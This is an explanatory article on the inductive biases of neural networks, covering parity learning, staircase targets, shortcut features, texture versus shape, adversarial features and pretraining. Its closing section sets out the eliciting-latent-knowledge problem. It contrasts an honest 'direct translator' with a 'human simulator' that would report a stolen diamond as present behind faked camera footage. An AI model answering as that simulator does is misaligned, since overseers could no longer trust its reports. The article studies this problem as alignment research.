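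In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer on the same problem, computing the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the bits. For 30 bits, accuracy did not rise above chance in any reasonable training time, even though the layer had 300 ReLU units and 45 would have been enough to represent any of the parities.

### Why the slopes reveal so little

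If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to a weight is the average, over all inputs, of (output − label) × *r*, where *r* is the rate at which the output changes with that weight at a given input. Only the average of label × *r* depends on the secret subset, so gradient descent can learn about the subset only through the correlation between the label and *r*.

There are 2³⁰ possible subsets, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. *r* can be written as a weighted sum of all these parities, its Fourier-Walsh expansion, and the squared coefficients add up to the average of *r*². So the squared correlation, averaged over the subsets, is the average of *r*² divided by 2³⁰, or about a billionth of it. The correlation is typically the square root of that, about 3 parts in 100,000.

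A batch of *N* examples estimates the slope with a random error of roughly 1/√*N*. Reducing this error to the size of the signal takes about a billion examples per step, which is as many as there are possible inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network would not help.

The argument applies to any algorithm that receives only approximate averages over the data, known as a *statistical query* algorithm. It does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which uses the exact label of each example. In principle, gradient descent on very small batches can also avoid this limit. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that, from carefully designed starting weights, small-batch gradient descent can learn parities in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Such a network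 has separate parts that together imitate another learning algorithm, so the result is little evidence about networks with ordinary random weights.

### Small subsets are within reach

Gradient descent does much better when the subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 determined the label. They tried 15 network designs with many batch sizes, loss functions and kinds of starting weights. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers also succeeded, but less reliably.

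For a subset of *k* bits out of *n*, the number of steps grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*. Small subsets also leave far fewer possibilities to tell apart, since there are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30 but about 155 million ways to choose 15.

Accuracy stayed near chance for most of the training and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think the network was making gradual progress before the rise rather than searching at random. A random search would often succeed early, but none of a million runs did. More units would also speed up a random search, but making the network wider brought diminishing returns. And while the loss was flat, the weights were already moving steadily in a useful direction.

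A single ReLU unit shows where this direction comes from. Suppose it has 31 inputs coded as ±1, all its weights are 1, and the label is the product of 4 of the inputs. The unit is active when most inputs are +1, and its output then changes with weight *i* at a rate equal to input *i*. The slope for weight *i* therefore depends on the average of label × input *i* over the active cases. Multiplying the label by one of the four relevant inputs cancels that input and leaves a product of three, while multiplying by any other input gives a product of five. Whether the unit is active is a majority vote of the inputs, which correlates more strongly with a product of three inputs than with a product of five. The slopes are therefore about 0.0025 in size for relevant inputs and 0.0003 for the others. Averaging over a few million examples would make this gap detectable, and training can amplify it step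 by step.

### Labels that follow no rule

Random labels are the opposite case. A list of 1,000 random labels has no description much shorter than 1,000 bits, yet neural networks can learn one. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs that fitted such a list completely, and Varma and colleagues trained networks that memorised random answers to addition problems.

Memorising is easy for gradient descent because it can correct each error separately. A large network has enough adjustable weights to change its output at one training input without undoing its answers at the others, so it does not have to discover which parts of the input matter. Memorising also has far more acceptable solutions, since any function that gives the right 1,000 answers will do, whatever it outputs elsewhere, while only one function is the secret parity. Together, the two cases show that gradient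 descent can fit training data that has no short description and can fail to find a rule that has one.

### Reaching a complex function in steps

A longer target can be easier to learn than a shorter one that forms part of it. Suppose an input has 100 bits coded as ±1, and compare two targets:

- the staircase, *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃
- the product alone, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

With the staircase, the average of target × *x*₁ is 1, so the slopes point to the first bit from the start. Once some hidden units respond to *x*₁, the slopes also depend on the average of target × *x*₁ × *x*₂. This is also 1, so the second bit becomes easy to find, and then the third in the same way. With the product alone, both averages are 0. Only the product of all three bits correlates with the target, so the network has to find all three at the same time.

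Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved in *The merged-staircase property* that a network with one hidden layer can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to the number of input bits, *d*, but can't learn the product from that many. A method that only adjusts weights on a fixed list of features needs on the order of *d*³ examples for either target. The network's advantage on the staircase therefore comes from building new features during training.

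*The staircase property* by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) reports the same contrast in a deeper network. A residual network with 30 input bits learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, picking up the products from shortest to longest. When the same network was trained with the same settings on the ten-bit product alone, it learned nothing, although this product is the last term of the staircase.

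The *leap* extends the idea to other targets. We list the products in a target in order and count how many new bits each product adds to those already used. The leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes it as small as possible. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that the number of steps grows as *d* to the power (leap − 1), or as *d* if the leap is 1. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

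| Target | Leap | Steps with 100 bits | Steps with 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ | 4 | 1 million | 1 billion |

During training, the loss plateaus while the network searches for the next group of bits, then drops sharply. Each plateau lies near a *saddle point*, where all the slopes are zero but the loss still falls in some directions, so researchers call this pattern *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. In one experiment with 100 bits, the target was the sum of four terms, *x*₁ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 bits. The network learned the terms one after another, with a plateau before each.

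The general rule is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using a network with one hidden layer and a modified training procedure. The rule also has exceptions among symmetric functions. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training, especially in deeper networks. At least the first stage does occur in networks trained on real data. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier explained most of what a network did early in training, before the network learned more complex functions.

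Designers can sometimes supply the missing steps. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of images of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way, meaning whether that number was even or odd. Networks trained only on this label learned slowly, and with enough images per set they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that were also given the direction of each line learned much faster, though they were trained for only 2,500 steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) concerns transformers that write out intermediate results, which turns a long parity into a series of exclusive-ors of two values. A complex intended solution can therefore be learnable if its parts already help predict the labels or if the training data include them separately.

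### Two architectures on the same parities

One architecture can learn a rule more easily than another, even from the same data. Alasdair Paren's *Sometimes less is more* compared transformers with *multilayer perceptrons*, ordinary networks of fully connected layers. In the basic task, half of the *d* input bits determined the label, and both kinds of network trained for up to 10,000 steps on batches of 256 examples.

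As one might expect, the multilayer perceptron learned longer parities when it had more training data. It reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits with 8,000 examples, and reached 22 bits with 80,000. The transformer also learned 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more. When every batch contained fresh examples, it failed on anything above 10 bits. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on 18 bits, with 10,000 steps and with a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set.

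| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new inputs, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Accuracy on new inputs, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the labels, even though the rule takes only about 16 bits to state. With 80,000 examples it could not even fit the training set in 10,000 steps, but ten times as many steps gave perfect accuracy. More data therefore slowed training down without making the rule unlearnable. (Both pairs of figures for 8,000 examples come from runs of 10,000 steps, so the gap between them indicates how much results vary by chance.)

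Paren then added noise, so that the parity gave the right label in only 60 to 90 per cent of the examples. The noise harmed transformers less than multilayer perceptrons, which often memorised the wrong labels, but increasing the number of bits harmed transformers more. The two architectures differed most when the inputs contained five simple cues, each right 60 per cent of the time, and one longer parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both fitted the training data but generally failed to learn the reliable parity once it had 10 bits or more. With a constant supply of fresh examples, multilayer perceptrons improved, while transformers often got worse.

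The transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the multilayer perceptron. Size alone does not explain its difficulty with long parities, since a multilayer perceptron with about 2,000 weights learned parities of 18 bits from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 had difficulty learning parities of 8 bits. The two also differed in learning rate, regularisation and the way they received the input. The results therefore show that the two training set-ups favour different functions, but not which part of the set-up is responsible.

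### When noise makes the wrong function attractive

The transformer's tolerance of noise has a drawback. *Trapped by simplicity* examines it by randomly flipping input bits in the training data, leaving the labels correct, and testing whether models learn the rule for clean inputs. On majority votes of 3 or 5 bits, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did.

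These two functions are special because applying the true rule to the noisy bits is also the best way to predict the label, though for majority this requires an odd number of bits. This isn't true of the rule "yes if both bits are 1". If each bit has a 32 per cent chance of being flipped, two observed 1s were both originally 1 only 46 per cent of the time (0.68 × 0.68). The best prediction is then always no, so a network that minimises its loss will not learn the rule.

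Of 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 bits, transformers learned only those for which the true rule was close to the best prediction from noisy inputs. On the others, they still came near the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but gave wrong answers on clean inputs.

Such failures could be entirely due to the loss, so Peters and colleagues constructed a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive alternative predicted noisy data almost equally well. Transformers still learned the alternative. When the researchers added a penalty for low sensitivity, some transformers learned the true rule, but only if the penalty's strength was within a narrow range. This is good evidence that the transformers' bias, and not just the loss, can determine which of two functions they learn when both fit about equally well. The evidence is limited to noise that flips bits independently, often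 at higher levels than natural data may have.

### Whether the measures usually agree

Paren lists rival definitions of simplicity and remarks that they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, so they are probably highly correlated except in specially constructed cases. If they are, designers could use whichever measure is easiest to compute. Paren gives no data for this, but several results are relevant to it.

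Some results support it. Description length and ease of learning were correlated in the experiments of Marty and colleagues, though partly because they estimated description length from ease of learning. Several measures of simplicity also agreed in the networks with random weights that Valle Pérez and colleagues and *Neural Redshift* examined. But that agreement covers only the functions such networks commonly produce, which may not include the intended solution.

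Training can also change the preferences that starting weights give a network. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 per cent, although every network fitted the training images almost perfectly. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. The study measured accuracy rather than simplicity, but it shows that how a pattern in random networks carries over to trained ones can depend on the training method. Smoothness and weight norm also gave conflicting results for the trained image classifiers that researchers scored by effective degree.

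Even two highly correlated measures of simplicity would rank many pairs of functions in opposite orders. If their correlation across functions is 0.9 and their scores follow a bell curve, they disagree on about 14 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. For two functions that differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation on the first measure, the chance that the second reverses their order rises to about 39 per cent. An intended solution and a shortcut that both fit the training data may well be this close.

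The measures also disagree on functions that aren't contrived. The parity constraint that Kumar and colleagues' network failed to learn, for example, came from the physics of quantum error correction. The measures disagree even on exclusive-or and majority. Exclusive-or has the shorter formula, but majority has the lower sensitivity and a leap of 1 instead of 2.

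## Features that are easy to read out

A network with random weights responds more strongly to some features of its input than to others. Gradient descent starts from these responses, so a feature that is easy to extract from them is easier to learn. This ease of extraction is another measure of a feature's simplicity within a particular network.

### Linear probes

A network's *activations* are the numbers its hidden units produce for each input. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations while the network's weights stay fixed. Like a single unit, the probe outputs yes if a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. The *linear decodability* of a feature is how well such a probe predicts it.

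With two activations, every input is a point in a plane and the probe's threshold is a straight line. Suppose the activations *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, so the points are the corners of a square. A vertical line separates the corners where *a* is 1 from those where it is 0, so a probe can decode *a* perfectly. No straight line separates the corners where the exclusive-or of *a* and *b* is 1 from those where it is 0, because the corners in each pair are diagonally opposite. A probe therefore can't decode the exclusive-or perfectly, and neither can a single unit.

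A further layer can change this by adding a unit *h* that is 1 only when *a* and *b* are both 1. A weighted sum of the three activations then gives the answer:

| *a* | *b* | *h* | *a* + *b* − 2*h* | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The new unit makes exclusive-or easy to read out, although it adds no information, since *a* and *b* already determine its value. A feature can therefore be easy to read out from one layer but not from another.

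A successful probe shows that the activations contain a feature in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the network's answers change, as Marty and colleagues did by shuffling one cue at a time. Neither test shows whether training would favour the feature in a new network. That requires comparing how decodable the feature is before training with what the network relies on afterwards.

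### Information that a limited decoder can use

Ordinary information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. If we encrypt a collection of photographs, the encrypted files contain as much information about which photographs show dogs as the originals do, because anyone with the key can recover the originals. But a classifier without the key would find the encrypted files much harder to learn from. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, use this example to explain *V-information*, which counts only the information that a chosen family of decoders, V, can extract:

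V-information = uncertainty without the activations − uncertainty with the activations

Each uncertainty is the average of −log₂ *p*, as in description length, for the best decoder in the family. For a feature that is present half the time, the uncertainty without the activations is 1 bit. If the best linear probe is always 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the V-information is 0.53 bits. For the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*, the best linear probe assigns a probability of one half every time, so the V-information is zero, but it is the full 1 bit if V contains every possible function.

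*Description-length probing* also measures how many examples the probe needs. It uses the same prequential coding as Marty and colleagues, in which the probe predicts each label after training on the earlier ones, and adds up the bits needed to encode the labels. Two probes can both reach 95 per cent accuracy, but the total is much lower for one that gets there after 100 examples than for one that needs 10,000. This makes it easier to compare flexible probes, which can learn to compute a feature that the network never extracted.

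### What an untrained network already represents

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether how easily a feature can be decoded before training predicts what a network learns. They used two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Before training, colour was the easiest feature to decode from the upper layers of both networks, followed by shape and then texture. A probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet.

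They then trained networks on images in which two features each predicted every label. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. In both cases, the same feature had been easier to decode in the untrained networks. Sometimes the other feature became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

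Those results concern what the networks represented, but another experiment also measured what a network used. Each input had 32 bits. An easy feature depended on 16 of them, and a single linear layer could extract it. A difficult feature depended on the other 16 and required an exclusive-or. The difficult feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples, then tested it on inputs where only one of the features was informative. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time, the network relied on it more than on the difficult one. Because there were so few examples, this may partly reflect the trade-off between a rule's complexity and the amount of data.

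Probes could decode the easy feature fairly accurately even when it was unrelated to the labels. They could decode the difficult one reliably only when the network was using it, and more flexible probes did little better. So being able to decode a feature was good evidence that the network used it if the feature was difficult, but poor evidence if it was easy.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets in which they could vary the two separately. Each example had two numbers, one for the intended or "core" feature and one for a shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90 per cent of the time. They multiplied each number by its own fixed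 random pattern and by an *amplification* factor, then added the results to produce an input of 100 values. Greater amplification made a feature more available.

A simplified case shows why amplification can matter. Suppose a single linear unit predicts a label of +1 or −1 from an object's colour and shape. Both inputs always have the same sign as the label, but colour is +3 or −3 and shape is +1 or −1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so if both weights start at zero, the weight on colour stays three times as large as the weight on shape. The unit fits the labels with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so colour contributes 0.9 to an output of 1 and shape contributes only 0.1.

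If colour and shape sometimes disagree, a linear unit can learn from the data which is more reliable and adjust its weights to compensate for the difference in size. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias towards the more available feature. They measured this bias against a statistically optimal classifier, since even an ideal learner should make some use of a shortcut that helps predict the label.

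When both features were equally predictive, the nonlinear networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one setting that produced a bias towards the shortcut, it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature but was right only 85 per cent of the time. Deeper networks had a larger bias. The same effect appeared in images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A convolutional network relied more on the larger object even when the smaller one was more predictive.

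They also derived a rule for the trade-off in very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of its average in one class from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has 1.04. According to the theorem, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger *a* × μ, so it is more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature's amplification is more than 1.24 times the other's. In a linear network, amplification does not affect this sensitivity. The proof relies on several approximations, and the two sensitivities differ only in the ninth derivative of the network's response to rescaling. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the bias but not whether it is large enough to matter.

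More realistic images gave similar results. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, a network had to identify the type of bird. The bird's type matched the label 99 per cent of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy fell on images where bird and background conflicted, far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on these images improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Because they changed availability directly, this is good evidence that availability affects what a network learns.

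Availability is harder to isolate when researchers cannot control the data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the true label. The measure also failed to detect a shortcut that a network learned after another shortcut.

### Ten thousand features in one image model

To study features that a network learns for itself, Fel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer, about five times as many as the layer had units. Each feature was a direction in the space of activations. They defined a feature's complexity as 1 minus its average V-information across the network's layers, using linear probes as the decoders. In a four-layer network, a feature with V-information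 of 0 at the first three layers and 1 at the last would have a complexity of 0.75.

Simple features included sky, sea, lines and, less obviously, the text of watermarks. Ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. The network needed many more layers to make whiskers decodable than it did for sky, although the two may seem equally simple to someone describing a cat.

Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5 between complexity and how late a feature became decodable. Importance here means a feature's average contribution to the score for a class. Important features were not especially simple after one pass through the data, but after 90 passes, simple features generally contributed more than complex ones.

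This could mean that the network came to rely on features because they were simple. But the most important 1 per cent of features became simpler during training, as the network made them available in earlier layers. So importance may also make a feature simple, and the correlation at the end of training does not distinguish the two effects. The study examined only features that one network had learned, so it cannot show which features were too complex to learn at all. Its complexity measure also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible to decode linearly, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge is untrue early in training.

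### A digit above a photograph

A neural network can rely on one feature and ignore another that is obvious to people. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked pairs of images. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. A person could sort these images using either half.

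Four standard image classifiers learned to perfectly sort images that each contained a digit and a photograph, and all four relied only on the digits. Swapping the photographs between images did not change their answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy on the photographs alone. But the photographs were much harder to read out. A linear classifier trained on the pixels gets 99.9 per cent of the labels right from the digits and only 68.9 per cent from the photographs.

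The digits were also slightly more predictive, so this experiment alone does not show that networks sacrifice accuracy for simplicity. Shah and colleagues tested this with artificial data. One feature allowed 95 per cent accuracy with a single threshold. Each of the others was perfectly predictive, but the label alternated across seven intervals of the feature's values, so using it required six thresholds. Fully connected networks relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks reached 100 per cent with the same number of examples. Combining several trained networks did not solve the problem, because they all relied on the simple feature.

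Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers use artificial or partly artificial datasets for these experiments because there is no general definition of a feature. Such experiments show that a network can completely ignore a perfectly predictive feature, but not how often this happens with natural data, where features are rarely so separate. The result also depends on the network. Teney and colleagues found that a learned activation function made networks rely more on the photographs in similar images.

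### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people and networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. An algorithm made 1,280 of these images by transferring the texture of one picture to another. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The table shows the share of answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture.

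| Who or what classified the images | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | 81% |

For the last row, the researchers gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. This made texture useless for predicting the label but mostly preserved the shapes. The network's architecture was unchanged, so much of its preference for texture must have come from the training data. In ordinary photographs, small patches are often enough to predict the label. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10 per cent of restyled ones.

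Texture is not always the simpler feature for a network. In the images that Hermann and Lampinen used, shape was easier to decode than texture before training, and networks preferred shape.

Researchers have since questioned what the percentages measure. Hermann and colleagues found that networks tend to favour whatever covers more of an image, and in the conflicting images, texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks like ResNet-50 typically choose the texture 70 to 80 per cent of the time. But removing texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images did.

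Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, that a network that recognises the shape in 8 per cent of the images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80 and 20 per cent. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they identified the shape in only 4 per cent of the conflicting images on average and the texture in 21 per cent. People often disagreed about which texture an image contained. On a new set of images that showed one clear cue at a time, the same networks identified 46 per cent of shapes and 63 per cent of textures.

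In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured the effect on accuracy, instead of using images with conflicting cues. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods can substantially reduce this reliance. They also found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

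*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that networks trained to generate images are much more biased toward shape than traditional convolutional networks, so the original percentages are a poor guide to image models in general. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that standard convolutional networks depend more on local detail than people do, whether we call that detail texture or local shape.

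### Patterns that people cannot see

Some useful features don't correspond to anything people notice. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but enough to make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these alterations exploit patterns that really predict the label.

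*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to each image. A feature is *useful* if that number correlates with the label, and *robust* if the correlation remains after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. For example, if the labels are +1 and −1, label × feature might average 0.9 for one feature and 0.3 for another. If the adversary's change lowers the product by 0.5 on every image, the averages fall to 0.4 and −0.2, so both features are useful but only the first is robust.

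To test whether non-robust features are enough for learning, the researchers made a training set that looked mislabelled. For example, they might take a photograph of a dog, randomly choose the label "cat", alter the photograph imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and store it with that label. People still saw a dog, and no visible feature predicted the labels across the whole set. Even so, a new network trained on these images was reasonably accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The imperceptible patterns must therefore predict the true class in ordinary photographs as well.

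Some of these patterns may be familiar to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) says that some adversarial examples may exploit blind spots in a particular network instead of predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also accept this possibility.

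The experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows that non-robust features are predictive and learnable, but not that networks learn them more easily than ears or tails. In the paper's formal model, a classifier uses every useful feature it has, however hard that feature was to extract. The result matters for simplicity mainly because it adds to the list of features a network could use. Designers who compare their intended solution only with shortcuts they can see may overlook other rules that fit the data just as well.

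### What pretraining makes available

*Pretraining* trains a network on a large, general dataset. *Fine-tuning* then adapts the network to a particular task, usually with much less data, starting from the features that pretraining built. As with conditional complexity, a rule can be simple given these features even if it would be very complex to learn from scratch.

This can reverse a preference, for example in the linear unit that received colour and shape. If pretraining makes the shape signal six times as strong, shape arrives as +6 or −6, while colour still arrives as +3 or −3. After fine-tuning from zero weights on the same examples, shape contributes 80 per cent of the output, up from 10, and colour contributes 20 per cent, down from 90. Pretraining can also supply a combination such as *h*, which makes exclusive-or linearly decodable, so the network no longer has to learn that combination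 during fine-tuning.

The experiments on restyled images show that features learned from one dataset can be useful on another. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained only on restyled photographs had the right label among its top five guesses for 82.6 per cent of ordinary ones, while a network trained on ordinary photographs did so for 16.4 per cent of restyled ones. They also trained a network on both kinds, then fine-tuned it on ordinary photographs. An object detector built on this network scored 75.1 on a standard measure, compared with 70.7 for one built on a network pretrained only on ordinary photographs. This shows that pretraining affects later performance, but the researchers did not test which features the detector relied on.

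*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that training image networks with guidance from language made them rely more on shape and less on texture. This may be because people's descriptions usually name objects, so the guidance favours features that distinguish objects as people do.

Pretraining can also make some features harder to use. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to recognise one feature, the features it didn't need generally became less decodable than before training. They warn that pretraining may suppress features that a later task requires. Pretrained networks can also still rely on shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues found that the availability of the background still affected how well ImageNet-pretrained networks recognised birds.

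All these experiments used image networks or small artificial tasks, so applying them to language models requires a further inference. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, which should lead it to represent many of the things people write about. Suppose a company fine-tunes such a model to identify complaints, and every complaint in the examples happens to be rude. The model may already represent both complaints and rudeness, and either would fit the labels. The image experiments suggest that the fine-tuned model is more likely to rely on whichever feature was easier to decode beforehand, so it is worth probing for both before fine-tuning. Finding that complaints are easy to decode would not be enough, because rudeness might be even easier.

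## Whether honest answering is simpler than predicting human answers

Truth and human opinion can be hard to separate in training data. Suppose a company trains a network to answer questions, using only questions whose answers people are sure of, and in every example the true answer is also the one a person would give. The network could learn to give the answer that its own model of the world represents as true, or the answer a person would give. These two rules produce different answers only where people are wrong or unsure, which is where the company would most like help.

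Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote about this choice in 2021. After years of conversations, he had the impression that many of the machine learning researchers who are optimistic about the problem expect to find a way to make networks learn the honest rule. Much of that optimism rests on the idea that honesty is simple.

### The hopeful argument

The argument has four premises:

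1. To do its task well, the network builds a model of the world, and this model represents facts that people would like to know.
2. "Say what you believe" is a simpler rule than "say what a human would say", because the network already has the beliefs and only needs to put them into words.
3. Both rules fit the training answers, because people were right about all of them.
4. Training favours the simpler of two rules that fit equally well.

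If all four are true, the network should answer honestly even when nobody can check. Suppose it infers from executives' movements that a merger is coming, so it buys the company's shares. When someone asks about the company, it should mention both the merger talks and the merger it expects.

Christiano called the honest rule the *intended policy* and the alternative the *instrumental policy*. The instrumental policy gives whatever answer scores best in training, so when people supply the training answers, it predicts their answers. Researchers now usually call a system that follows the honest rule a *direct translator* and one that predicts human answers a *human simulator*.

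### The diamond and the camera

These names come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery. People can watch the diamond's room through a camera but can't follow what the machinery does. A network called the *predictor* takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

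A predicted video can look good because a thief will have tampered with the camera. To predict the fake picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. A second component, the *reporter*, reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened.

Christiano and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that the predictor and the person both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on certain others. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while one of the person's variables is the location of the diamond. The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. To locate the diamond, it finds the points that contain diamond and checks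 whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | It is gone | It is gone |
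| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | Diamond | It is gone | It is there |

The two reporters disagree only in the last case, and people can't label that case correctly, so the training data cannot include it.

Better feedback does not fully remove the ambiguity. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Developers can base feedback only on what they observe, and a system that predicts their evaluations can score perfectly under any conditions. The theorem does not show whether training is more likely to produce an honest system or one that predicts evaluations. That depends on the learner's inductive bias, so the argument for expecting honesty has to rely on simplicity.

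The 2021 report looks for worst cases. It proposes a training method, then tries to describe a plausible predictor for which the method would produce a human simulator. Such a counterexample shows that the method can fail, but not that it usually does.

### Penalising complexity

Penalizing the reporter's complexity during training is one way to strengthen the hopeful argument. A human simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, including all the concepts, the relations between them and a way of drawing conclusions. A direct translator only needs to define each concept in terms of the predictor's variables, and it needs only a few of these definitions if it has to answer just one kind of question.

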